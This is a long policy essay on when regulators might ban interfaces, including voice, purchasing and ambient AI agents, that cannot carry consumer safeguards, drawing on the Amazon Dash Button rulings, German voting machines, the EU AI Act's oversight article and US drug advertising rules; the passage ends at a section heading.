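# When to Prohibit an AI Interface That Cannot Carry Required Safeguards

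## What it means to ban an interface instead of a message

Many laws protect buyers, patients and investors by requiring something to happen at the right moment, such as showing a price before a purchase, giving a warning before use, or offering a chance to refuse. These protections depend on the channel through which a person deals with a seller or a machine, and some channels cannot carry them. A regulator then has to decide whether to ban the channel itself, regardless of what anyone says or sells through it. AI systems that talk, shop or listen without a screen now raise this question, which German courts faced earlier with a much simpler device, the Amazon Dash Button.

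### The Dash Button case

The Dash Button was a small plastic device with a Wi-Fi connection, a brand's logo and a single switch. Amazon introduced it in the United States in 2015 and in Germany and Britain a year later, for ordering goods such as detergent, cat food and toilet paper. According to OLG München's *IPRspr 2019-34* (2019), a published extract from the Munich Higher Regional Court's judgment, the customer installed Amazon's shopping app on a phone, used it to connect the button to the home network, and chose the exact product the button would order. The app showed the price, the quantity and other details during this setup. After that, one press of the switch sent the order, even with the phone turned off.

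Amazon built in some protections, but they all took effect after the first press. At the service's British launch, Amazon (2016) said that customers received a phone notification with the item, price and delivery date as soon as an order went through, and had some time to change or cancel it. The legal news service Out-Law reported in *Amazon Dash button launch may run into problems with EU law* that the system also blocked new orders for 24 hours to prevent accidental repeats.

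Article 8(2) of the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) requires a trader who sells to consumers electronically to make them aware, clearly and prominently, of the goods' main characteristics and total price directly before they order. The trader must also ensure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges a duty to pay. If the order is placed through "a button or a similar function", the button must carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. Otherwise, the consumer does not have to honour the order. Section 312j of the German Civil Code puts these rules into national law. The legislators had websites in mind, and the German text uses *Schaltfläche*, the usual word for a button on a screen, whereas Amazon's button was a physical one.

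The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia sued Amazon and won before the Munich Regional Court on 1 March 2018. The Higher Regional Court upheld the judgment on 10 January 2019. According to the headnotes in OLG München's *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (2019), the switch lacked the required words, and the customer did not get the product information and the total price immediately before ordering. Two of Amazon's contract terms were also void. One let the price, taxes, delivery cost and supplier change between set-up and a later order. The other let Amazon send a substitute of the same type and brand if the chosen product was out of stock.

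These terms made the missing price much more serious. As Verbraucherzentrale NRW pointed out in *Amazons Dash Button bricht Gesetze auf Knopfdruck* (2018), a customer might press the button months after choosing the product, so even one who remembered the original offer perfectly could not know the terms of the order. In *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button* (2019), the German lawyer Rolf Becker compared pressing the button to a lottery. The price could change, but the clause kept Amazon to the same brand, so his joke that someone might press for Ariel and receive Persil goes too far.

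According to the law-firm site Legal Patent, Amazon argued that the orders fell under an exemption for household goods that a trader delivers on frequent and regular rounds. It also argued that the button was not a medium of electronic commerce because it could reach only the customer's own Wi-Fi. The courts replied that pressing the button while the network was running was enough by itself to send Amazon a binding offer. Before the case came to court, Amazon told Out-Law, in *Amazon rebuts claims its Dash Button service breaches German consumer laws*, that the app gave customers all the information they needed and that the notification showed the price. The Regional Court later rejected both points because, according to the law firm SVLAW's summary in *Amazon Dash Button*, a notification after the order came too late and information at installation had no effect on later orders.

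After the appeal judgment, Amazon called the decision "against innovation" and said, in a statement carried by Out-Law, that it stopped customers from judging for themselves whether the button was a convenient way to shop. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz in *Ordering at the push of a button?*, critics in the technology sector similarly argued that customers had installed the device deliberately and could cancel or return an order. This argument has some merit, since a household that buys the same detergent every month may not want to read the price each time. But a right to return goods shifts the work to the customer. Becker notes that the customer has to declare the withdrawal, prove it if necessary, send the goods back in time and perhaps pay the postage. The argument that customers consented at set-up would also have been much stronger if Amazon had kept the price they agreed to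 then.

Amazon stopped selling the buttons early in 2019 and stopped taking orders from them worldwide on 31 August. According to Engadget's *Amazon will disconnect Dash Buttons on August 31st* (2019), Amazon said customers had moved to virtual buttons on its website and app, appliances that reorder by themselves, subscriptions and Alexa. It did not mention the ruling. This explanation is plausible, because a German injunction gave Amazon no legal reason to switch off buttons in America, though pressure from consumer groups may have contributed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Amazon's last complaint on 13 October 2020, more than a year after the buttons stopped working. The case is therefore useful for its legal reasoning, but it is poor evidence of how a ban affects a market.

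### Rules on form, content and conduct

A *safeguard* is something the law requires to protect a person, such as a disclosure, a consent, a confirmation, a way to stop, or a record. Section 312j contains two safeguards: the information before the order and the acknowledgement of a duty to pay. An *interface*, or channel, is the means by which a person and a system exchange information, such as a screen, a voice call, a button, or an always-on microphone. A *form rule* applies because of the interface used, whatever is said or sold through it.

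The duty to label an order button is a form rule, which applies regardless of the product or the seller's honesty. A ban on advertising a false price is a content rule, because it restricts what a trader may claim, whether on a poster or in an app. The court objected to Amazon's substitution clause under a conduct rule, which bars traders from using unclear terms to reserve the right to send different goods, however the order is placed. An age limit on buying alcohol is a rule about who may buy or use a product. One device can break several of these rules at once, as the Dash Button did. It matters which one a regulator relies on, because Amazon could have fixed the void clauses by rewriting them, without changing the button.

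Form rules are easier to enforce because an inspector can check a device once instead of examining every message that passes through it, and does not need to find a victim. The breaches in the Munich judgment, for example, do not depend on any customer having paid too much. However, form rules also bind sellers whose customers know exactly what they are buying and are content.

At the consumer centre's request, a German court barred Amazon from using the Dash Button without the required label and information. Amazon could still sell a button that had both. The court applied a general rule about form to a device that did not meet it, and the press reported the result as a ban. American guidance follows the same logic. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told advertisers that they should not use a device or platform that cannot clearly show a disclosure their online advertisement needs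 to avoid being deceptive.

A legislature can go further and prohibit a type of interface. This is faster and more certain than litigation. The German litigation ended four years after the button's launch, and the device stayed on sale for most of that time. But the legislature, unlike the Munich court, must be right that the whole type fails, including versions that nobody has built yet.

### Incapable, or only badly designed?

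*Structural incapacity* means that an interface cannot carry a safeguard, however well the product is built. If a product omits a safeguard it could have carried, it has an ordinary defect, and the usual remedy is an order to fix it. The Dash Button has both kinds of fault.

The missing label was an omission, since Amazon could have printed the words on the switch and moved the logo to the casing. It could not have relied on the app instead, as the EU Court of Justice's later judgment in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022) shows. A hotel guest had clicked "complete booking" on Booking.com, failed to turn up, and received a bill for €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count in deciding whether a customer has acknowledged a duty to pay, because customers should not have to infer that duty from the surrounding steps. It added that changing the words on an electronic button places no significant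 burden on a trader. Changing a printed switch costs a little more, but not enough to alter the argument.

The price was harder to show because Amazon's prices changed and the button had a fixed label but no display. No software update could have made the button show the current price before the customer pressed it.

A small price display would probably have solved the problem. The device would have had to show the product, quantity and total price, using data received from Amazon before the order. To save battery, it might have needed one press to fetch the price and a second to buy. Customers would then have lost one-press ordering, but they could still have ordered from a button on the dishwasher, and with a proper label the device would have fallen outside the injunction. A cheaper solution was to fix the product and price for a period and print both on the casing next to the switch.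 This would have given customers the information at the right moment without any electronics, but Amazon would have carried the risk of price changes.

Whether an interface can carry a required disclosure depends on which of its features are held fixed. A physical order button with no display was structurally incapable of disclosing a price that changed, but other physical order buttons could do so. A law against all "physical order buttons" would therefore have banned devices that could comply. Banning only devices that cannot show the current price before an order would have avoided this problem, and would have come very close to the rule Germany already had. A regulator who claims structural incapacity needs to name the feature that causes it.

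An Austrian case allows a rough comparison of two interfaces. The Vienna Commercial Court found the same gaps in orders placed through Amazon's Dash Button and through Alexa: customers did not get enough information about the goods, the total price and their right to withdraw, and did not expressly confirm a duty to pay. Amazon improved Alexa's ordering process during the case and withdrew the button, according to *Bestellmodus bei Amazons „Alexa“ und „Dash-Button“ nicht gesetzeskonform* (2021), a statement by VKI, the Austrian consumer association that brought the claim. An Alexa speaker can read out the price and wait for the customer to agree. The association does not say that the improvements made Alexa fully lawful, but they show that an omission that can be repaired in one interface can be nearly impossible to repair in another.

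### Three AI interfaces

A *voice-only agent* is an AI system that communicates with people only by speech. Unlike the Dash Button, it can state a price and ask for confirmation. But listeners cannot reread its words, skim a long list of terms, or compare two offers side by side, so it is unclear whether a safeguard still works when the agent speaks it aloud.

A *purchasing agent* is an AI system that can conclude contracts or make payments for a person. In 2016, Amazon offered a simple forerunner alongside the Dash Button, a service that let a washing machine reorder its own detergent. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, the law professor Christoph Busch (2026) cites estimates that AI agents could handle 10% to 20% of e-commerce transactions by 2030. He observes that many consumer rules assume a human at a screen and become "structurally impossible" to meet when agents deal with traders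 through APIs, the interfaces by which programs exchange data directly. The Dash Button lacked a display to inform the customer who pressed it, whereas a trader dealing with a purchasing agent may supply every detail with no human there to read it.

An *ambient assistant* is an AI device that senses its surroundings continuously, without being addressed each time, such as a pendant that records its wearer's conversations. It mainly poses a problem for *bystanders*, people the device records or affects who are not its users. The owner can read a notice and accept terms during set-up, but a friend across the table has done neither and may not know that the device is listening.

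### The order of decisions

These descriptions do not yet justify a ban. A regulator first has to make seven decisions in order, because each one narrows the next. A regulator who starts by choosing a prohibition will tend to define the interface to fit it, and will have little to say if a court asks why a less restrictive measure would not be enough.

1. State the safeguards. For the Dash Button these were the product details and total price directly before the order, and an explicit acknowledgement of the duty to pay.
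2. Measure the interface against each safeguard separately. The button could have carried the acknowledgement but not a changing price.
3. Look for a *second channel*, another route, such as a text message or web page, that supplies a safeguard the main interface lacks. Amazon's app was one, and it failed because its notification arrived after the order.
4. Ask whether a cure exists, in a label, a redesign or a change to the terms of sale.
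5. Choose the instrument. The main alternative to a prohibition is a *condition of access*, a rule that allows an interface only if a stated control is in place. The Munich injunction worked in this way.
6. Check legality, meaning both the regulator's own powers and any limits that constitutional or trade law sets on closing a whole medium.
7. Draft the rule, describing the interface by the feature that makes it fail, and consider a *sunset*, a date on which the prohibition ends unless it is renewed.

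## Write each safeguard as a test and measure the interface against it

Consumer laws usually describe safeguards in general terms. The EU's requirement that prices be clear and prominent was easy to apply to the Dash Button, which showed no price. It is harder to apply to a smart speaker that reads out the price once while the customer is cooking, because two inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether the price was clear. Before a regulator decides that an interface cannot carry the required safeguards, it needs a test for each one that different laboratories could run on different products and expect to agree on the result.

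### Seven functions to test

Most safeguards perform one or more of seven functions, each of which depends on particular properties of the interface. *Capacity* is how much information a person can take in through the interface in the time available. *Timing* is whether information or a control reaches the person while they can still act on it. *Persistence* is whether information stays available and unchanged. *Reach* is whether the interface can inform everyone affected and tell them apart where necessary.

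| Function | Test | Example of a pass mark | Property needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform before commitment | Ordinary users state the price and main terms just before an order becomes binding | 90% know the price, and scores on other terms are within 5 points of a printed notice | Capacity, timing |
| Obtain consent | Users answer a request with yes, no, something unclear, or silence | In 300 trials without a yes, the system never goes ahead | Timing |
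| Allow correction | The tester plants a wrong quantity or address in an order | 90% of users find and fix it before the order takes effect | Timing, persistence |
| Allow a stop | Users try to stop the system at random moments, including while it is talking | It halts within two seconds in all 300 trials | Timing |
| Leave a record | Users look for the terms a year later, without the seller's help | 95% find them, and every copy matches the original | Persistence |
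| Alert bystanders | People who know nothing about the device enter the room | 90% realise it is recording before it stores their speech | Reach |
| Establish who is using the device | Children, visitors and a television try to place an order | Fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed | Reach |

These pass marks are examples, and a regulator would adjust them to the harm at stake. A mistaken grocery order costs a few euros, but an agent that keeps transferring savings after its owner says "stop" can cost far more. A user who confirms dozens of purchases a day may start agreeing without listening, so a consent test with one purchase per person would overstate how well the product obtains consent. Testers would also need an experiment to find out whether bystanders notice a recording light.

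The figure of 300 trials comes from the chance that a device passes *n* independent trials in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if it fails each one with probability *p*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. Thirty trials without a failure would be compatible with a rate of nearly 10%. The trials also have to vary in ways that could affect the result, since 300 successes with one speaker's accent are poor evidence about other accents.

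The table compares spoken terms with a printed notice because many people do not take in printed terms either. The legal scholar Joasia Luzak, in *Will the imaginary active consumers please stand up?*, cites research suggesting that consumers pay little attention to information before a contract and probably cannot understand it when they do. If 40% of people understand a term on paper and 38% understand it when they hear it, a ban on voice would single out one channel for a weakness that both share. However, with a relative pass mark, a bad printed notice sets a low standard for everything else. An absolute mark makes more sense for the price, because a buyer who does not know the price cannot judge the offer.

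EU law already makes this kind of comparison for cancelling. According to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*, since 19 June 2026 traders who conclude contracts through an online interface have had to let consumers withdraw through the same interface. The aim is to make withdrawing as easy as buying. A tester could turn this into a pass mark by comparing the number of steps each takes.

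### Speaking speed and reading speed

The obvious objection to voice is that it is slow. Suppose a lender has to give each customer a 450-word notice. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the notice takes three minutes to hear. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The average for reading aloud is 183 words a minute, according to the same paper.

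| Channel and rate | Time for 450 words | Words in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech, 150 words a minute | 3 min | 75 |
| Slower silent reader, 175 | 2 min 34 s | 87 |
| Reading aloud, 183 | 2 min 28 s | 91 |
| Average silent reader, 238 | 1 min 53 s | 119 |
| Fast speech, 275 | 1 min 38 s | 137 |

Reading instead of listening saves the average customer 67 seconds and a slower reader only 26. A difference this size will rarely make voice incapable of carrying a notice, particularly for a loan that takes years to repay. Speech can also be sped up. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a journal article on reading and listening rates, refers to several studies in which listeners still understood well at up to 275 words a minute, faster than the average person reads. Not everyone could follow a contract at that speed, but a voice agent can let each customer choose the pace.

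The most important information is usually short. "The total is 42 euros 50 including delivery. You can cancel within 14 days" has 14 words and takes under six seconds to say. Saying that a caller is an AI, as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires in many cases, takes even less time.

A fixed slot is a tighter limit. A 30-second advertisement has room for 75 words at an ordinary pace, a sixth of the lender's notice. The EU Court of Justice considered such limits in *Walbusch*, a 2019 case about a German clothing company that printed order coupons on its advertising leaflets. EU law allows a trader who uses a medium with limited space or time to give only the essential information there and the rest by other means. Luzak explains that courts must assess the limit objectively. A trader who chooses very large type cannot then claim a lack of space, because the court can ask what would fit in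 the smallest type the average targeted customer can read. On her reading, though, the court accepted that cost also matters and did not expect advertisers to pay for longer television slots.

That approach is reasonable for deciding whether a trader may shorten a notice, but it would make a ban too easy for a regulator to justify. The advertiser runs out of words because the ad slot is short, and could buy a longer one. A telephone agent has no slot, so how much it can say depends on how long the customer will listen. A tester can measure that by recording when people interrupt or hang up.

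### Scanning, comparing and going back

Voice has a more serious disadvantage when people need to search. Brysbaert found no evidence that readers have several "gears", except for the difference between reading a text and scanning it. Someone who wants to know the cancellation fee can scan the lender's notice for a heading or a euro sign. A listener has to wait for the fee to be read out, which takes a minute and a half on average if it could be anywhere in a three-minute recording. If the recording can only restart from the beginning, each later check takes about as long.

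Comparing two offers is harder still, because the listener has to remember the terms of one while hearing the other. *Are working memory and behavioral attention equally important* points out that listeners also have to follow the speaker's pace, whereas readers set their own. *Converging Development of English as Foreign Language Listening and Reading Comprehension Skills* describes a theory that listeners are at a disadvantage early in comprehension, when they recognise words, because sound fades within a few seconds. In this theory, listening and reading share the later process of building up meaning.

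Experiments on schoolchildren suggest that reading improves ordinary comprehension modestly compared with listening. In *The impact of expressive language development and the left inferior longitudinal fasciculus*, children answered questions about passages they had read or heard, and reading reduced the likelihood of poor comprehension by 12.6% (hazard ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.93). The type of passage made a much bigger difference, with a hazard ratio of 2.18 for expository passages, which explain something, compared with stories. Contract terms are closer to exposition than to stories, so rewriting a notice in simpler language might help more than moving it from a speaker to a screen.

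*The effect of audio-support on strategy, time, and performance on reading comprehension* describes a smaller experiment that gives some idea of the drawbacks of following a voice. Researchers gave 35 secondary school students, 18 of them with dyslexia, texts with and without an audio version. The students wrote summaries, answered open-ended questions and judged statements.

| Task | Minutes, text only | Minutes, text and audio | Score, text only | Score, text and audio |
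|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 2.05 | 2.37 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Open-ended questions | 1.96 | 2.84 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Statements | 1.49 | 1.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Audio added time to every task, and the open-ended questions had the largest increase, 45%, possibly because students waited for the voice to reach the relevant passage when they could have jumped to it. Scores on those questions rose on average, but only among students without dyslexia, and the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

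Neither experiment used contract terms or adult customers, and the students in the second always had the text in front of them. A regulator considering a ban on spoken terms would need more direct evidence. It could randomly assign adults from the product's intended market to read a notice, hear it once, or hear it from an agent that answers questions. Everyone would state the price, find a particular term and choose the cheaper of two offers. The experiment would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct answers from 80% to 70%.

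The group with the question-answering agent matters most. A customer who asks an AI agent about the cancellation fee can get the answer in a few seconds, perhaps faster than by searching a page, so results for recorded announcements may not apply. But the customer has to know what to ask. A person scanning a page may notice a fee they had never considered, and an agent can only imitate this by mentioning unusual terms without being asked. If voice works as well as print for conveying the price and finding a known term but worse for comparison, the regulator has a case against selling complicated products by voice alone, but not against voice in general.

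### Records and the "durable medium"

A customer who understands everything in a conversation may still need proof of it a year later. EU consumer law addresses this need with the *durable medium*, defined as any instrument that lets consumers store information addressed to them personally, consult it for as long as they may need it, and reproduce it unchanged. This definition is a test of persistence and doesn't require paper or any other particular technology.

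The leading case concerned a website that charged €96 for a year's access to software downloads. Customers had to tick a box waiving their right to withdraw, which the site and the confirmation email explained only behind a link. In *Content Services Ltd v Bundesarbeitskammer* (2012), the Court of Justice of the EU rejected this arrangement for two reasons. The law required consumers to "receive" the information without having to act, and a link required them to click. The web page was also not a durable medium, because nothing showed that the seller couldn't change the text later. The court reasoned that a substitute for paper is acceptable if it performs the same functions as paper.

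Five years later, the court had to decide whether a mailbox inside a bank's website passed the test. VKI, the Austrian association that later challenged Alexa, brought the case. BAWAG, an Austrian bank, sent customers notices, including changes to their contracts, through this mailbox, where they could read and print them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 25 January 2017* (2017) accepted that some websites are durable media, as the court of the European Free Trade Association had done in 2010. It set two conditions. Neither the bank nor the company running the site must be able to alter the messages. If customers have to visit the site to learn about a message, the bank must also alert them, for example by writing to an email address they regularly use. An alert inside the bank's own mailbox does not count, because nobody can reasonably expect customers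 to keep checking every such service.

Informing people and leaving them a record are separate duties. ECC Netherlands' *Court of Justice* describes a case about the ticket seller Tiketa, in which the court let a trader put important information in general terms that the customer actively accepts before buying. The trader still had to send a confirmation afterwards on a durable medium, such as paper or email. A voice agent could likewise pass a test for informing the customer during a call but fail a test for leaving a record.

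A recording that only the company holds would also fail, because the customer does not possess it and the company could delete it. An audio file sent to the customer appears to meet the definition, which does not mention text, but the customer would have difficulty finding one promise in a 40-minute recording by ear. The test for records should therefore check whether the record still exists and measure how long people take to find a term in it.

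### Voting machines without paper

The clearest failure to leave a record involved voting machines. About two million people in five German states voted on computer-controlled machines in the 2005 federal election, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). The machines, made by the Dutch company Nedap, guided voters through a small display and stored votes only in electronic memory. A built-in printer could print the totals at the end of the day, but there was no independent record of individual votes to check them against.

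Two voters challenged the machines, and the court ruled that their use had been unconstitutional. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". A message on a display was not enough, because voters could not tell whether the machine had stored the choice they made. Faulty or manipulated software could also affect every machine that ran it, while falsifying paper ballots on that scale takes far more effort and carries a high risk of discovery.

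The government relied heavily on official testing. A federal technical institute had examined sample machines and the Interior Ministry had approved them, but the ministry refused to publish the test reports because they contained Nedap's trade secrets. The Federal Constitutional Court said that even full publication, including the software's source code, would not have helped much, because only specialists could have evaluated the material and the inspection would have taken place long before anyone voted.

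Supporters argued that the machines prevented accidental invalid votes and counting mistakes, and produced quicker results. The court replied that a machine could still prevent those errors while creating a separate record, for example by printing each vote for the voter to check before casting it. Speed did not justify the loss of control, since German officials usually announced a preliminary result within hours anyway. The court left the 2005 election result in place and allowed electronic voting in principle. However, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*, that was the last federal election in which Germany could use them. A rule that permits an interface on one condition can end its use if nobody thinks the condition is worth meeting.

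*No e-voting in Germany*, an article by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the Dutch government had already suspended electronic voting after hackers tampered with similar machines in 2006, and that Ireland had already banned it.

American states moved back to paper more gradually. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 gave them money to replace punch-card equipment, and many bought touchscreen machines that kept no paper record. In 2006, machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice from about 18,000 voters in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Some of these voters may have skipped the race or overlooked it on the screen, and a fault may have lost other votes. A recount could not show what had happened, because the machines could only repeat their own totals. Florida switched to paper ballots in time for the 2008 presidential election, and most other states have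 since replaced their paperless machines or added printers.

A voice agent that says "I have recorded your instruction" gives the customer the same weak assurance as the display on the Nedap machine. But the German standard is too strict for everyday purchases. The court based it on the role of elections in a democracy, where the public has to be able to check the people in power. A customer whose detergent order is wrong can complain, show a bank statement and get a refund.

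### Overseeing and stopping an AI system

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools" (European Commission, *Article 14*). These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its decisions, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

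Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

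The article sets no numerical pass mark for effective oversight, but a tester could supply one. For example, the tester could secretly insert a wrong result into one in every 50 cases. The share of these errors that supervisors catch measures whether they can monitor the system, and the share they approve gives an estimate of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which Article 14 mentions. To test the stop control, the tester would measure how long the system takes to stop and then inspect the state it leaves behind. An agent that stops quickly but is halfway through moving money between two accounts has not stopped in a safe state.

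Article 14 protects people through a supervisor, who usually works for the organisation using the system. A bank could therefore run a voice-only service for loan applicants while its own staff read transcripts on a screen and had a stop button. The service might satisfy Article 14 without giving applicants any way to correct a mistake, so a regulator has to test the interface that each person uses. Article 14 also applies only to high-risk systems, and most shopping assistants are unlikely to count as high-risk.

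### Common testing mistakes

Counting the words an interface delivers does not measure how much people understand. *Listening comprehension in a home language*, a study of people in Germany who speak Russian at home, found that participants answered 75.7% of questions correctly when they had to understand single words and 66.7% when they had to understand a whole text. Individual scores also varied much more for texts, with a standard deviation of 21 points compared with 12 for words. A test that checked only whether listeners caught the words would have overestimated their understanding, especially for the weakest listeners.

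Testing on the wrong people has a similar effect. A company's own engineers know the commands and roughly what the notice contains, so they will pass tests that a new customer fails. Even a benchmark that seems neutral can favour able users. The Psychologist quotes Brysbaert's warning that a target of 300 words a minute is unrealistic for most readers. In *Walbusch*, the court used the average member of the group the trader was targeting. Luzak points out that this would allow a national court to consider that advertising leaflets often go to elderly people who need larger type. Testing only people who see and read well can also bias the results against voice, because it leaves out customers for whom a spoken notice is the only one they can use without help.

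Finally, a regulator may test the products currently on sale and wrongly conclude that no better version is possible. The Court of Justice of the EU avoided this mistake in its 2012 *Content Services* judgment. The company had argued that more advanced sites could preserve information, and the court left that point open and ruled only on the site in front of it. A ban on all web pages as records would have excluded the secure mailboxes that the court was willing to accept in 2017. *Bingo Voting Increases Security of Voting Machines* (2009), which the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published on the day of the German voting judgment, promoted a machine whose count people could check. Ordinary voters may not have been able to follow that method without expert help, but it was a reason to test the new machine before condemning the whole type.

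The opposite error is to excuse an interface because somebody might fix it one day. A regulator can avoid both errors by giving manufacturers perhaps six months to submit their best working prototype that still lacks the feature in question, such as a screen. A prototype that passes at a reasonable cost suggests that the products on sale have an ordinary defect. If every prototype fails the same test, the regulator has evidence that the interface is structurally unable to carry that safeguard, though manufacturers may still be able to supply it through another channel.

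## Decide whether a second channel can supply what is missing

An interface that fails a test may still be acceptable if another route supplies what it lacks. A text message, for example, can supply the written record that a phone call does not leave. Amazon argued that its app supplied what the Dash Button lacked, but it lost because the app notified customers only after they had ordered. For almost thirty years, companies in the United States have advertised prescription drugs on radio and television without listing every risk, as long as they tell people where to find the rest. The government now plans to end this arrangement.

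### The brief summary

US law requires advertisements for prescription drugs to include a brief summary of side effects, effectiveness and contraindications, the conditions that make a drug unsuitable for a patient. The summary is usually long, because Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require it to disclose every risk in the drug's approved labelling, a technical document for doctors. In magazines, companies have traditionally reprinted the labelling's risk sections in small type.

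This is much harder on air. For many drugs the summary fills several pages, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026). At 150 words a minute, a 1,500-word summary would take ten minutes to read aloud, ten times the length of a 60-second commercial. In July 1997, the drug company Pharmacia & Upjohn tried a two-minute television advertisement for its contraceptive Depo-Provera. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive's *Rx ads reach couch potatoes* (1997) reported that nearly half of it was text.

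Television could therefore carry a lot of risk information, but few companies would pay for the time. The FDA's *Draft Guidance for Industry; Consumer-Directed Broadcast Advertisements; Availability* (1997) describes advertisements "of reasonable length" as unable to present a full summary. This limit is partly economic, and a regulator who relies on it has to say what length is reasonable.

Companies could also avoid the summary in two ways, according to *Prescription Drugs* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. A "reminder" advertisement named a drug without saying what it was for, and a "help-seeking" advertisement described a condition without naming a drug. Neither had to list any risks. The rule thus kept most full product advertisements off the air but allowed these two kinds, which told viewers almost nothing.

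### Pointing viewers elsewhere

Since the 1960s, FDA regulations had offered broadcasters an alternative. An advertiser could read out only the most important risks, in what the FDA calls the *major statement*, if it also made "adequate provision" for getting the full labelling to the audience. The FDA had never explained what would count as adequate. It did so in draft guidance in August 1997 and in a final version, the FDA's *Consumer-Directed Broadcast Advertisements* (1999), which describes four routes that an advertisement should mention:

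- a toll-free number, where callers can have the labelling posted or read to them
- a print advertisement running at the same time or, for smaller campaigns, brochures in places such as pharmacies and libraries
- a website
- doctors, pharmacists and other health professionals.

The FDA wanted all four because people look for information in different ways. Some had no internet access in 1999, and others did not want to identify themselves when asking about an embarrassing condition. A company that advertised nationally on television could not rely on a notice in a magazine that few shops sold. If the commercial was in Spanish, the other sources had to be in Spanish too, although the approved labelling could stay in English. The FDA asked for fewer sources when the advertisement was a telephone conversation, because the person on the line had already shown interest in hearing more.

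Companies had commercials ready. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that the FDA immediately objected to Schering-Plough's 30-second advertisements for the allergy drug Claritin, and they went off the air within a week. The FDA cleared new versions a week later, so the problem was an ordinary defect in the advertisements, unrelated to the medium.

Spending on advertising prescription drugs to consumers rose from $791 million in 1996 to $3.2 billion in 2003, according to *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*, a report for Congress (Vogt, 2005). Rosenthal, Berndt and Donohue (2002) pointed out that the surge began before the FDA's guidance, so the guidance may not have been the main cause. But television spending rose from $220 million in 1996 to $1.6 billion in 2000, according to a KFF Health News report on the same study. Television's share of the total rose from 28% to about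 65% in those four years, while spending on everything else grew by about half. This pattern fits the removal of an obstacle that affected only broadcasting.

Recent totals for drug advertising spending depend heavily on what the source counts. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review, puts consumer advertising at over $10 billion in 2024. *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026) reports $6.9 billion for television and $18.7 billion for digital media in 2025.

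### Do viewers look up the other risks?

In 1997 the FDA asked companies how many people used the other sources. Its questions and answers, *Consumer-Directed Broadcast Advertisements* (1999), rely mainly on surveys by *Prevention* magazine and Time Inc. People who wanted to know more most often asked a health professional. Smaller and roughly equal shares used the phone number, the website and the print advertisement. A clear majority remembered hearing about the phone number and the health professional, but few remembered a web address or a magazine. The FDA attributed this difference to the advertisements, which showed the phone number for far longer than the web address or the magazine.

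These answers show which source people prefer, but not how many viewers see the full list of risks. In an FDA survey, 56% of people who had seen a printed drug advertisement said they did not read the summary of risks, and 73% said so in a follow-up. If most readers skip a summary they already have, few viewers are likely to phone for one.

The FDA answered that no broadcast advertisement could hold enough information for even a medically trained person to decide whether to use a drug. It said that decision requires a conversation with a professional who knows the full labelling. On this view, the commercial only has to prompt that conversation, and the prescriber is the second channel that matters.

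The best argument for the 1997 system is that nobody can legally obtain the drug without a prescription. But a doctor can write the prescription without discussing the risks. According to GAO, surveys consistently found that about 5% of consumers, or 8.5 million people a year, had requested and received a particular drug after seeing an advertisement. HHS, the health department to which the FDA belongs, cites research in which doctors prescribed advertised drugs at a patient's request despite being ambivalent about many of them. Neither finding shows how many of these patients heard about the main risks before taking the first pill, which a regulator would need to know.

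### Making the spoken risks easier to follow

If few viewers look elsewhere for risk information, most viewers' protection depends on what they take in from the commercial. In the first two years after the guidance, the FDA objected to several television advertisements that showed distracting images while a voice read the risks. At least two others presented different risks in sound and on screen at the same time.

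The FDA later found in an experiment that viewers who heard a drug's risks while seeing matching text on screen remembered them better than viewers who only heard them. Congress had already required companies in 2007 to present the major statement in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner". The FDA proposed detailed standards in *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2010) and finished them in 2023.

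Under the FDA's 2023 rule, the major statement must use language consumers readily understand, and the speaker's volume, articulation and pace must make it at least as easy to follow as the rest of the advertisement. On television, the same information must also appear as readable text while the voice reads it, without sounds or images likely to interfere. Radio has no screen, so its listeners do not get the benefit the experiment found.

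Another approach is to say less. In *Disclosure Regarding Additional Risks in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Television Advertisements*, the FDA proposed a study of commercials that describe only a few serious risks and tell viewers there are others. The FDA thought people might remember those few risks, and what to do about them, better than a long list.

### The plan to end adequate provision

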